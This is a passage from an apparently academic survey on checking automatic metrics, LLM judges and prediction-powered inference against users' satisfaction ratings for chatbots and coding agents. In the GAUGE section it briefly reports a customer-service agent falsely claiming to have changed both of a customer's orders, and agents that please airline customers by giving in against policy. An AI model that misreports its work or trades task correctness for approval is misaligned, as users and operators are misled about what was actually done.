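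The judge's lack of access to the booking database is a less likely cause, because the USS annotators also had only the text. It would matter in live use, where a user may find out later that a booking failed. Both sets of human ratings are averages over several people who read the transcript, so even the correlation of 0.68 measures agreement with those readers rather than with the person in the conversation.

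### Checking against the original users

Annotators' ratings sometimes agree closely with users' ratings. Bodigutla and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 or higher between trained experts' and users' ratings of individual turns, but for TWIZ-v2 the correlation between annotators' and users' ratings of whole conversations was 0.24. A developer can't assume either figure will hold for a new product, and needs at least one test set rated by the people who had the conversations.

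*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Each method had to predict from a user's message whether the reply before it was one of these. Of the 824 messages, 17.8 percent followed such a reply. The paper scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision going down a list of messages ranked from most to least likely to follow a dissatisfying reply. A random ranking scores 17.8 percent.

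| Method | Assistant's reply only | User's next message only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 20.3% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.1, two examples | 18.9% | 26.1% | 20.7% |
| BERT-small, trained on the data | 32.0% | 33.1% | 33.0% |

BERT-small, a small, older language model trained on 60 percent of the messages, beat GPT-5.1 in every column, although some of its advantage may come from training on other messages from the test conversations. GPT-5.1 was barely better than chance when it judged the reply itself, as most language-model judges do.

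With both messages, it sometimes misclassified a change of subject as annoyance, as when a user who had asked about a search function pasted in the name of another function. The Copilot rubric counts an abrupt change of topic as a sign of dissatisfaction, so SPUR could make the same mistake. Some complaints are too short to recognise without the previous message. One user asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop, got one, and replied "SHORTER". Some of the methods that Saito and colleagues tried detected dissatisfaction better when they also had the user's previous message, probably because a sudden change in length or style is informative.

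Wang and colleagues tested a SPUR-style judge on the ratings behind PersTurnBench, which also came from the original users. Among the judges without information about the individual user, it had the lowest correlation with the ratings, partly because it produces only two labels. It was the best of them at finding dissatisfied turns, with an F1 of 0.30. However, flagging every reply would do about as well if 17 percent of the replies were dissatisfying. Their judge with a memory of each user's past ratings reached an F1 of 0.37.

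As with regression formulas, the training data should not include the test users. The exception is a predictor designed to use personal history, such as the memory-based judge, which needs to be tested on later conversations or different tasks by the same users.

### Measuring recall on dissatisfied users

Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are dissatisfied. A predictor that labels everyone satisfied is 90 percent accurate but useless for finding problems. A predictor that flags 60 of the dissatisfied users and 90 of the satisfied ones is only 87 percent accurate, but a developer who reads the 150 flagged conversations will find 60 real problems.

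The 150 flags also overstate the share of dissatisfied users, as 15 percent instead of 10. If the developer knows the recall (60 percent) and the false-alarm rate (10 percent), the correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate) = (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.10

Estimating recall requires many dissatisfied users. With 100 dissatisfied users and a recall of 60 percent, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 points. If 5 percent of users are dissatisfied, finding 100 takes about 2,000 rated conversations. *CAUSE*, a thesis chapter from Leiden University, proposes generating the missing cases by having a language model rewrite existing conversations so that the user would feel differently about them. The resulting test set is more balanced and can reveal a predictor that misses obvious failures, but generated complaints may be easier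 to recognise than real ones.

### Drift when the system changes

A predictor can become inaccurate when the assistant changes, even if the predictor doesn't. One of the hand-made features in Amazon's earlier Alexa models detected phrases such as "sorry" and "I don't know" in the replies. If a new system declines requests in other words, the feature stops working, and predicted satisfaction may rise even though the assistant hasn't improved. Embeddings depend less on exact phrases. Bodigutla and colleagues included conversations from two Alexa systems with different designs partly to test whether predictors stay accurate across systems.

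Language-model judges can drift too. Suppose a new version of the assistant asks more clarifying questions, so satisfied users rephrase their requests more often. If the predictor treats rephrasing as a sign of dissatisfaction, its false-alarm rate might rise from 10 to 15 percent while satisfaction stays the same. In the example above, it would then flag 195 users instead of 150. Correcting with the old rates gives (0.195 − 0.10) / 0.50 = 0.19, so dissatisfaction would appear to have nearly doubled.

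The remedy is to collect new user ratings after each major release and re-estimate recall and the false-alarm rate for that version. The developer should also keep a fixed set of older rated conversations and rescore it whenever the judge's model or prompt changes. Because the set is fixed, any change in the scores must come from the judge.

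## Using a metric to choose between two systems

A metric can be good at identifying dissatisfied users and still be a poor guide to which of two systems users prefer, because agreement with individual ratings is a different test from agreement with a ranking of systems.

Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, collected ratings that correlate much more strongly across models than across conversations. Each of 776 people talked for up to ten minutes with one of seven voice models, then rated the conversation from 1 to 6 on overall satisfaction, speech understanding, naturalness, quality of the responses and effectiveness at the task. Across the 776 conversations, the correlations between pairs of these ratings ranged from 0.52 to 0.79. Across the seven models' average ratings, they ranged from 0.95 to 0.99. Naturalness and effectiveness, for example, correlated at 0.53 across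 conversations and at 0.95 across models.

The figures differ because each model's average covers about 111 conversations, so differences in users' moods, tasks and strictness mostly cancel out. By a rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors, the choice of model accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in single satisfaction ratings. A metric that gave every conversation its model's average rating would rank the seven models perfectly but correlate with single ratings at only about 0.36 (√0.13). Conversely, a metric that picks out each model's angry users could capture much of the other 87 percent and still rank the models wrongly.

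Research on generated text has also found that metrics agree with people's judgements better across systems than across single texts. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, tested ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer. It agreed well with people's judgements across question-answering systems, but the correlation was only 0.31 across one system's answers. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites other studies with the same result.

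A high correlation across systems may be of little use to a developer choosing between two similar versions. Gan and colleagues tested seven models on about 16,000 items, and the benchmark scores correlated at 0.85 with users' satisfaction. With so few models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.98. The correlation also depends heavily on the two models that users liked least and that scored lowest on the benchmark, and it falls to 0.49 among the other five. The benchmark ranked 17 of the 21 pairs of models in the same order as users did. The other four pairs, including one tie, were all among those five models.

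*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) describes a similar finding from machine translation, where adding one outlier system distorted the correlation. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) reports a near-zero correlation between a word-overlap metric and human judgements for systems with close scores. In GAUGE, the error rate on close pairs was 31 percent.

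Gan and colleagues also fitted weights to the benchmark items to predict satisfaction, and reported a correlation of 0.98 for the best set of 100 items, but that figure includes predictions for models used in the fitting. For pairs of models left out of the fitting, the weighted items gave the right order 88 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent without weights.

### Nine film recommenders

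In *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, Bernard and Balog (2025) tested several metrics against users' ranking of nine chatbots that recommend films. They used 467 conversations, 42 to 61 per system, and each user had reported being satisfied or frustrated.

Researchers usually score such systems by Recall@1. The system receives part of a recorded conversation, and it gets credit if its first recommendation is the film named next in the recording. This resembles the answer keys of the 1990s, since the user might have been happy with many other films. Bernard and Balog also calculated the success rate, which is the share of conversations in which the user accepted a recommendation. They then proposed two new metrics. One is the share of recommendation rounds that end in acceptance, averaged over conversations. The other is a ratio of reward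 to cost, also averaged over conversations:

score = accepted recommendations / number of turns

Like PARADISE, this ratio combines success with cost, but it has no fitted weights. The table gives each metric's Kendall correlation with the satisfaction ranking.

| Metric | Conversations | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 (eight systems) | Recorded | 0.07 |
| Accepted share of recommendation rounds | Real users | 0.32 |
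| Success rate | Real users | 0.67 |
| Accepted recommendations per turn | Real users | 0.78 |
| Accepted recommendations per turn | Users played by a language model | 0.37 |
| Accepted recommendations per turn (eight systems) | Users following a programmed agenda | 0.14 |

Recall@1 was hardly better than a random ordering. Success rate and accepted recommendations per turn did much better, but nine systems are too few to choose between these two metrics. Nine systems make 36 pairs. A correlation of 0.78 means that 32 pairs are in the right order and four are in the wrong order, and a correlation of 0.67 means 30 and six, so the two metrics differ by only two pairs.

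The users' ranking is uncertain too. Each of the five least popular systems satisfied between 2 and 10 percent of its users, or about one to five people. If three more users of the eighth-ranked system had been satisfied, it would have come fifth. A language model also labelled which recommendations users had accepted, and only 61 percent of its "accept" labels were correct when checked against manual labels. Bernard and Balog found that the number of accepted recommendations per turn ranked the four most popular systems in the same order as users did, but those four are among the same nine systems, so the metric needs a test on others.

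To avoid recruiting people, Bernard and Balog also generated 200 conversations per system with each of two simulated users. Each simulated user received a goal, such as finding a 2016 film with Nicole Kidman and learning its plot. One used a language model to choose what to say, while the other chose its moves from an agenda and used a language model only to understand and write the messages. The language model's conversations put 24 of the 36 pairs of systems in the right order. The agenda-based user's conversations put 16 of 28 pairs in the right order, and gave by far the highest score to the system that real users liked least. That system had 0.298 accepted recommendations per turn with the simulated user and 0.004 with real ones, an error that running more simulated conversations would not correct.

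Bernard and Balog conclude that the language-model user is a viable way to compare versions of the same system, though not very different systems. Their scores give this conclusion limited support. Four of the designs have two versions, trained on different data. For two of these designs, the scores from simulated conversations put the versions in the same order as real users did. For the other two, the simulated scores differed by only 0.002, which is close to a tie.

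### When a change breaks the link

Suppose an assistant gets 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. Hard tasks take longer and annoy people more. The developer then adds a clarifying question, which lengthens every conversation by two turns (the question and the answer). The question otherwise makes no difference to easy tasks, but it helps the assistant with hard ones.

| | Average turns | Average rating |
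|---|---|---|
| Old version, easy tasks | 6 | 4.5 |
| Old version, hard tasks | 14 | 2.5 |
| Old version, all tasks | 10 | 3.5 |
| New version, easy tasks | 8 | 4.5 |
| New version, hard tasks | 16 | 3.5 |
| New version, all tasks | 12 | 4.0 |

In both versions, longer conversations get lower ratings, so the number of turns looks like a good metric. A line fitted to the old version gives

predicted rating = 6 − 0.25 × turns

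The formula predicts a rating of 3.0 for the new version's average of 12 turns, half a point below the old version's rating. The actual average rating rose by half a point. The formula was accurate for the old version because difficulty both lengthened conversations and annoyed users. The new version's clarifying question made conversations longer without changing the difficulty.

In medical statistics, a surrogate outcome is a measure that stands in for the result researchers care about. For example, patients with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress these heartbeats. A large trial reported in 1989 found that two of the drugs raised the death rate. In the same year, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when a surrogate can replace the real outcome in a trial. The surrogate must predict the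 outcome, and once its value is known, information about which treatment a patient received must not improve the prediction.

For a conversational system, the version is the treatment, the metric is the surrogate and the user's rating is the outcome. A developer can check the criterion by fitting

rating = a + b × metric + c × version

where version is 0 for the old system and 1 for the new one. If the metric captures the whole effect of the change, c is zero. In the example, b is −0.19 and c is +0.88, so the new version's ratings are 0.88 points higher than the old version's for conversations of the same length. The number of turns fails the test.

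The check requires ratings from both versions, so a developer still has to collect them the first time. A small sample may also fail to detect a c that matters, so the developer should check its confidence interval as well as its significance. A metric that passes for one kind of change may fail for another. For example, the word error rate could capture the effect of a better recogniser but would miss a change in how the system asks its questions.

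### Benchmarks and users' ratings of a coding agent

With several comparisons between systems, a developer can check directly whether changes in a metric go with changes in user ratings. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues did this for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2026, first released in 2025). Their method, PULSE, uses ratings from people doing their own work, and the study covers more than 36,000 sessions by about 15,000 users. The chat window asked for a rating from one to five stars whenever the agent finished a piece of work. Users rated 1,747 sessions, about 5 percent, and gave an average of 4.07 stars.

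The researchers randomly assigned each new conversation to one of two versions of the agent and ran each comparison for two to three weeks. They compared the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4, and later Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5. They also tested whether to show users the agent's plan and how soon the agent should condense its memory of earlier steps.

For the two changes of language model, they sorted the rated sessions by task type and matched each type to a public benchmark. The table gives the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and positive numbers favour GPT-5.

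| Type of task | Users' ratings | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Testing code | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Fixing continuous integration (automatic build checks) | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing issues in a codebase | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Web research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

GPT-5 did better on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven types of task. The correlation between the published differences in benchmark scores and in user preferences is 0.30, although Chen, Malhotra and colleagues report −0.18. For the change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, the published differences give a correlation of 0.63, close to the 0.66 they report.

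Seven types of task are too few to establish that the benchmarks worked better for one change than for the other. The 95 percent interval for the correlation of 0.30 runs from −0.58 to 0.86, which includes the figure for the other comparison. Some types of task had as few as 35 ratings, and even 35 for each version would leave a margin of error of more than half a star on the difference between two averages. Still, the disagreement on writing code from scratch is large enough to take seriously. A developer who chose by that benchmark alone would have expected users to prefer GPT-5, but users rated it significantly lower over all types of task.

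### Combining a few ratings with many predictions

When 5 percent of sessions are rated, a comparison of average ratings leaves out most of the data. PULSE uses the unrated sessions through prediction-powered inference, which predicts their ratings and then corrects the predictions.

The predictor in PULSE uses 15 features of a session. A language model labels nine of them, including the user's tone, the type of task and whether the agent misunderstood the request. The other six are counts or events from the logs, such as the number of messages and whether the agent uploaded its code changes with the command "git push". The predictions of a random forest trained on these features had a correlation of 0.29 with held-out ratings. Language models that read the whole session and judged it directly reached correlations between 0.14 and 0.23.

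For each version, the calculation has four steps:

1. Average the n real ratings.
2. Average the predictions for those same n sessions.
3. Average the predictions for the N unrated sessions.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3, multiply by a weight λ, and add the product to the average of the real ratings.

As a formula:

corrected average = mean rating + λ × (mean prediction, unrated − mean prediction, rated)

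The estimated effect of the change is the corrected average for the new version minus that for the old one. The weight λ comes from *PPI++* (2023) and determines how far to rely on the predictions. With λ = 0, the formula gives the plain average of the ratings. The variance of the corrected average, which measures how much it would vary between samples, is

σ²/n + λ² × s² × (1/N + 1/n) − 2λ × cov/n

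where σ and s are the standard deviations of the ratings and predictions, and cov is their covariance. The value of λ that makes this smallest is

λ = cov / (s² × (1 + n/N))

Suppose each version has 150 rated and 3,000 unrated sessions. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, close to that in PULSE, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.36, and the correlation between ratings and predictions is 0.30. Their covariance is 0.30 × 1.2 × 0.36 = 0.13, which equals the variance of the predictions, s², so λ is 1/1.05 = 0.95.

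| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, 150 rated sessions | 4.00 | 4.10 |
| Mean prediction, same sessions | 4.06 | 4.03 |
| Mean prediction, 3,000 unrated sessions | 4.02 | 4.06 |
| Correction | 0.95 × (−0.04) = −0.04 | 0.95 × 0.03 = +0.03 |
| Corrected average | 3.96 | 4.13 |

The rated sessions of the old version happened to be slightly better than its typical sessions, and those of the new version slightly worse. Correcting for this raises the estimated gain from 0.10 to 0.17 stars.

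With the best λ, the variance becomes (σ²/n) × (1 − r² × N/(N + n)), where r is the correlation between ratings and predictions. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive this result and the corresponding one for comparing two groups. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so if r is the same for both versions,

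width with predictions / width with ratings only = √(1 − r² × N/(N + n))

In the example, the ratio is √(1 − 0.09 × 3,000/3,150) = 0.96. The interval for the gain narrows from ±0.27 to ±0.26 stars, and the developer still can't tell whether the new version is better.

Whatever the value of r, a predictor that is wrong about a change also doesn't bias the comparison, because each version's own ratings correct its predictions. The formula based on turns would predict an average of 3.0 for the assistant with the clarifying question, whose true average is 4.0. But the prediction is equally low for rated and unrated sessions, so the error cancels and the corrected average is close to 4.0. A metric that fails Prentice's criterion can therefore still reduce the number of ratings needed, but it can't replace them.

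A metric can save more human ratings when both systems respond to the same inputs. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of ratings saved is then about the square of the correlation between the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores on each input. A metric that correlates negatively with people's judgements also saves ratings, because λ becomes negative. Two systems can't have the same live conversation, but both can write the next reply at the same point in a recorded one, as in PersTurnBench, and people can then rate some of the pairs of replies.

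### What correlation a 40 percent gain implies

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues report that PULSE made confidence intervals about 40 percent narrower on average. The formula gives the correlation needed for this. A width ratio of 0.6 means a variance ratio of 0.36, so r² × N/(N + n) must be 0.64. With about 20 unrated sessions for each rated one, r² must be 0.64 × 1.05 = 0.67, so r must be 0.82. Even with unlimited unrated sessions, r would have to be 0.80. At the random forest's correlation of 0.29, the intervals should be only about 4 percent narrower.

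The next table shows the same calculation for each comparison. The intervals are for the change in satisfaction, and PULSE calculated them from 150 ratings per version.

| Change | Ratings only | With predictions | Narrower by | r required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.0% to 11.8% | 2.0% to 8.1% | 61% | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −13.6% to −1.3% | −11.6% to −2.1% | 23% | 0.65 |
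| Showing the plan | −0.3% to 10.9% | 1.4% to 4.9% | 69% | 0.97 |
| Condensing memory at a different point | −4.7% to 11.0% | −1.6% to 13.2% | 6% | 0.34 |

Only the memory comparison fits a correlation of about 0.29. The researchers attribute the differences between comparisons to how well the predictor explains each set of sessions. In a sample of 150, chance could raise a correlation of 0.29 to about 0.43, but not to 0.95. If a single rating of a coding session were as unreliable as the film ratings that Müller and colleagues studied, no predictor could correlate with it above 0.55, and the largest possible gain would be about 15 percent.

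A more likely explanation is that the random forest predicted the same ratings it was trained on. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, call this double-dipping and show that it makes confidence intervals too narrow. Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions*, describe the extreme case of a model that has memorised its training ratings. Its errors on the rated sessions are all zero, so with λ = 1 the corrected average equals the average prediction for the unrated sessions. In the worked example, the interval would shrink from ±0.27 to about ±0.02 stars, even though the model had learned nothing that helps it predict ratings for new sessions.

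The results for other predictors in PULSE support this explanation. A logistic regression, which can't memorise ratings, had a held-out correlation of 0.24 and narrowed the intervals by 3 to 6 percent, close to the 3 percent the formula gives. The random forest's held-out correlation was only slightly higher, yet it narrowed the intervals by about ten times as much on average. The paper describes using held-out predictions to measure the correlations, but doesn't mention using them in the correction step.

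The remedy is cross-fitting, as in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). As in cross-validation, the developer divides the rated sessions into, say, five parts and predicts each part with a model fitted to the other four. For each unrated session, the developer averages the five models' predictions. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that if the rated sessions are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased with any learning algorithm. About 13 percent of the raters in PULSE rated more than one session, so each person's sessions should stay in the same part.

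Chernozhukov and colleagues tested this procedure on a trial of monthly cash payments, using the outcomes of only 10 percent of participants and predicting the rest. Their best predictors, which combined language-model predictions with background data, reduced the variance by 15 to 46 percent, so the intervals were about 8 to 26 percent narrower. The intervals contained the full trial's result 94.7 percent of the time, close to the intended 95. Chaganty and colleagues, whose metric had a correlation of 0.31 with single judgements, saved 7 to 13 percent of the cost of human evaluation. PULSE's predictor has almost the same correlation, so by the formula it would save about 8 percent of the ratings.

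If the PULSE intervals were only 4 percent narrower than those from ratings alone, and the estimates stayed the same, two of the three significant results would no longer be significant, because the intervals for Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for showing the plan would include zero. The third result, that users rated GPT-5 below Claude Sonnet 4, would remain because it is significant from ratings alone.

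For a developer planning a comparison, the number of ratings therefore matters more than the predictor. With a standard deviation of 1.2, an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 stars requires about 565 ratings per version. At a 5 percent response rate, that takes 11,300 sessions per version. A predictor with a correlation of 0.29 reduces the number needed to about 520 ratings per version. With 150 ratings per version, as in PULSE, the smallest difference a test would detect 80 percent of the time is about 0.39 stars.

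With very few ratings, predictions can make the estimate worse, because the developer has to estimate λ from the same ratings. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that a predictor helps only above a minimum sample size, which depends on the correlation r. For normally distributed data, Song and colleagues quote the threshold r > 1/√(n − 2), under which a predictor with a correlation of 0.29 starts to help at 14 ratings.

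### If raters differ from non-raters

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the rated sessions are a random sample of all sessions. It measures the predictor's error on the rated sessions and applies the same correction to the rest. If satisfaction affects whether people rate, in ways that the logs don't record, the correction is wrong. Song and colleagues point out that every method is then biased, including the plain average of the ratings.

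The bias may cancel out in a comparison. Suppose users who don't rate are 0.3 stars less satisfied than the method assumes. If this is true of both versions, both averages are too high by about the same amount, and the difference between them is still right. But suppose the gap is 0.3 stars for the old version and 0.5 for the new one, perhaps because the new version's clarifying question makes impatient users leave before the rating request. The comparison then favours the new version by about 0.19 stars too much, which is more than the 0.17 gain in the worked example.

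Chen, Malhotra and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on all 15 features. Users who rated had sent more messages, and the other differences were small, so the researchers think users who didn't rate probably have similar problems. The comparison covers only what the logs contain, not what those users thought. The difference in messages could also affect the comparison of models. In the rated sessions, users sent an average of 13.5 messages with GPT-5 and 19.2 with Claude Sonnet 4. If people who send more messages are more likely to rate, the two models' ratings may come from different kinds of users.

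A developer can start by comparing the share of sessions rated in each version. If it is 5 percent for one and 3.5 percent for the other, the change has affected who rates, which may explain part of the difference in average ratings. Equal shares are reassuring but don't prove that the same kinds of people rated. The developer can also offer reminders and payments, which help to reach non-raters, for a small random sample of sessions from each version, then use those ratings for the correction and the volunteers' ratings only to train the predictor.

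## When satisfied users have not got what they came for

Developers accept a metric if it predicts users' ratings, and they prefer a new version of a system if its average rating is higher. Both rules mislead developers if users give high ratings to conversations that didn't give them what they came for.

### The case for satisfaction

PARADISE is based on the premise that a dialogue system's main objective is to satisfy its users, and researchers still work from that premise. Wang and colleagues, for example, trace their use of satisfaction ratings back to PARADISE. The main argument for the premise is that only users know what they wanted, whereas an answer key records what an experimenter assigned to them.

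Li and colleagues provide evidence for this argument in PersonaCUABench. They took 74 web tasks that already had automatic checkers and had a language model play 44 people who requested those tasks in their own words, sometimes leaving out details or adding conditions. Across nine agents, the average share of requirements met fell from 0.69 with the original instructions to 0.44 with the personal requests. Some of the lost points were not due to mistakes by the agent. Apart from runs in which the agent stopped early at the user's request, 17.1 percent of those that lost points missed only requirements the user had never mentioned. For example, one older simulated user asked for a gym nearby, although the original task named three businesses. The agent found a gym and satisfied the user, but the checker failed it on every requirement.

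The checkers could also score runs too highly. The agent met every requirement in 646 runs with personal requests, yet the simulated users gave the top rating in only 62.7 percent of these runs and 3 or lower in 25.9 percent. With the original instructions, the figures were 84.1 and 9.5 percent. Presumably, many users had asked for something that the checker did not test.

Sometimes people come for the experience itself. In *Current practice in measuring usability*, a review of 180 studies, Hornbæk (2006) cites the argument that people often use technology at home for the experience, not to reach a goal. Someone chatting to pass the time has no task that could fail, so satisfaction may be the only sensible criterion. The argument is weaker for users who need something specific, such as a refund.

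### Satisfied readers and failed tasks

Many teams decide which version of a customer-service agent to release without involving real customers. One language model plays the customer, another scores the transcripts, and the team releases the version with the higher score. If the team validates the scoring model at all, it usually checks the scores against people's satisfaction ratings. In GAUGE, Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon tested whether this procedure selects agents that complete the customer's task. They used the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench, where success depends mainly on the final state of the database.

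Three people read 150 of these conversations without knowing the outcomes and rated satisfaction in each from 1 to 7. Their ratings agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.79). Two language-model judges' ratings correlated with the panel's at 0.85 and 0.83 (Spearman), so by the usual standard the judges were well validated. The table compares conversations that the panel rated 5 or higher, which Bodhwani and colleagues call satisfied, with the others.

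| Panel's satisfaction rating | Conversations | Failed the task | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or higher | 40 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Below 5 | 110 | 63 | 57.3% |
| All | 150 | 86 | 57.3% |

Tasks were just as likely to have succeeded whether or not the conversation was rated satisfied. Forty conversations are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 18 percentage points. The correlation between satisfaction and success over all 150 conversations is stronger evidence. It was −0.15, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.30 to +0.01, so even a weak positive link is unlikely in this sample. The panel also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return, and none of these correlated with success beyond 0.17 in either direction.

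In one retail conversation, a customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to size small in purple. The agent said it had changed both orders, but it had changed only one. The panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7. A judge with access to the agent's tool calls gave it 7.

The panel's instructions explain part of the result. Bodhwani and colleagues told the raters to judge "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and added that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. Raters who follow these instructions will try to ignore whether the problem was solved. They also had nothing at stake, whereas a customer whose order has not changed will eventually receive the wrong shirt and may revise her opinion.

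The choice of conversations matters too. Bodhwani and colleagues ran one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 12 configurations, four of which they deliberately impaired by cutting off its replies, limiting its steps or ending the conversation at the first error. They publish the panel's average for each configuration, so the 150 conversations appear to come from this set. The eight working configurations averaged 4.17 and the four impaired ones 3.35, so the raters noticed some of the damage. The exception was a version that ran out of steps before it could finish any task. It still averaged 4.64, because each turn seemed helpful until the conversation stopped.

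The crippled versions had low ratings and almost always failed, which should produce a positive correlation between ratings and success. Since the overall correlation was slightly negative, the working versions probably got higher ratings when they failed than when they succeeded. Airline policy could explain this. Nearly half of the airline tasks require the agent to change nothing, usually by refusing a request, so an agent that gives in pleases the customer but fails the task. A low rating for a proper refusal accurately reflects the customer's opinion, but success on these tasks means doing what the airline wants.

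GAUGE also includes conversations between real people and mathematics tutors. One person asked how many passes 11 players make if each passes three times to every other player. Each player makes 30 passes, so the answer is 330. The tutor said 165, and the person rated the conversation 10 out of 10. Of 31 conversations rated 8 or higher, 12 contained a wrong answer. This shows that people with a real question can miss a wrong answer, but without the error rate over all 50 graded conversations, it doesn't show that the ratings were uninformative.

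### A judge that knows what the agent did

Bodhwani and colleagues then scored about 3,700 conversations by 25 agents, built from 14 models from six companies, with most models run at two randomness settings. They gave one judge only the visible conversation and told it to react like an ordinary shopper. They gave the other the customer's goal and the tool calls as well, and told it to grade like a supervisor, putting company policy and task completion first. The failure rate was 40.2 percent overall, 32.7 percent among conversations that satisfied the shopper judge, and 20.0 percent among those that satisfied the supervisor judge.

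The shopper's approval was therefore slightly informative on this larger set, but far less so than the supervisor's. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on its access to evidence. But the two judges also answered different questions, so some of the supervisor's advantage may come from its instructions. The supervisor was also strict. About 2,200 conversations succeeded, but it was satisfied with only 1,168 of them, along with 292 that had not succeeded. A team that shipped only what the supervisor approved would reject nearly half of the successful conversations.

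A measure already available in the logs, whether a conversation ended normally, did worse. When Bodhwani and colleagues tried it, it detected the crippled agents, but 96.5 percent of the failed conversations in the full set had ended normally.

### Ranking agents that are nearly equal

The supervisor's average scores ranked the 25 agents in almost the same order as their verified success rates did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Much of this agreement is due to the agents' wide range of ability, as their success rates ran from 28 to 87 percent. The next table groups pairs of agents by the gap between their success rates.

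| Gap in success rate | Pairs | Pairs in which the judge preferred the worse agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points or more | 211 | 2 (0.9%) |
| Less than 10 points | 87 | 27 (31%) |

A developer usually has to choose between two agents that are close, and close pairs made up 55 percent of all pairs among the better half of the agents. The 95 percent interval for the judge's error rate on close pairs runs from 12 to 50 percent, and an error rate of 50 percent is no better than chance. The judge put the three OpenAI agents in the top three places, but by success rate they came third, seventh and ninth.

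Some of these errors may come from noise in the success rates. Each strong agent's rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference between two agents has a standard error of about 4. If two agents truly differ by 3 points, the measured order will be wrong about a quarter of the time. Bodhwani and colleagues argue against this explanation because different judges made mistakes on different pairs. Yet the average of four judges made the same number of mistakes as the best single judge. The only remedy that worked was to declare a tie whenever the gap between two scores was within their sampling noise. This halved the error rate to 14.8 percent but left more than half of the close pairs unranked.

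The shopper also ranked widely separated pairs correctly about 90 percent of the time, since weak models tend to be both unhelpful and unpleasant. But its mistakes were large. It gave an average of 5.60 out of 7 to one version of Qwen3-32B, which succeeded on 37 percent of its tasks, and 5.56 to GPT-5.4, which succeeded on 77 percent.

All 25 agents talked to simulated customers, and the choice of simulator affected the results. When Bodhwani and colleagues replaced the model playing the customer but kept the same agent and tasks, the agent's success rate fell from 32 to 21 percent, though the ranking of the 25 agents hardly changed. The customer's personality also affected satisfaction scores. The success rate was 38 percent with both anxious and skeptical customers, but their average ratings differed by 1.2 points out of 7.

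### Programmers and legal requirements

The people in the next study talked to the system themselves. For *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) recruited 49 programmers to use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. An NFR, or non-functional requirement, concerns a quality of the whole program, such as security, rather than a single feature. The programmers had to find out how far iTrust, a medical records system, met requirements from HIPAA, the American law that protects health information. Two experts had agreed on the right answers. After removing poor-quality responses, the researchers had 34 conversations, with 406 turns in total.

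For each requirement, Copilot had to rate how fully the program met it on a four-level scale, explain its rating, and point to the relevant code. The programmers then rated their agreement with each part from 1 to 4.

| Part of the answer | Average agreement | Match with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| How far the program meets the requirement | 3.27 | F1 of 0.38 |
| Explanation | 3.31 | Text similarity of 0.52 |
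| Location in the code | 3.34 | F1 of 0.20 |

Random guessing among four equally common levels would give an F1 of about 0.25, so Copilot's 0.38 is poor. The published F1 of 0.20 for the location may be too high. Precision was 0.151 and recall 0.142, and an average F1 computed on the same answers can't be higher than their midpoint, 0.147, so the published calculation probably leaves some answers out. Agreement was slightly higher for the location than for the other two parts, although Copilot did worst at finding the right code.

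One requirement was that the system have procedures for creating passwords. Copilot pointed to a file that resets passwords, and the programmer strongly agreed. The answer seems plausible unless someone opens the file and considers the difference between creating and resetting a password. No real patients' records were at risk, so the participants had little reason to check.

### Testing the regression

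Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues also collected the PARADISE survey and fitted a formula to it. From 21 candidate measures and 32 conversations, backward elimination kept three:

satisfaction = −0.58 × words per reply − 0.49 × "given data" turns + 0.42 × times the assistant took the initiative

All terms in the formula are z-scores, and task success is not one of them. The programmers preferred a brief, proactive assistant, and the researchers concluded that being right did not predict satisfaction.

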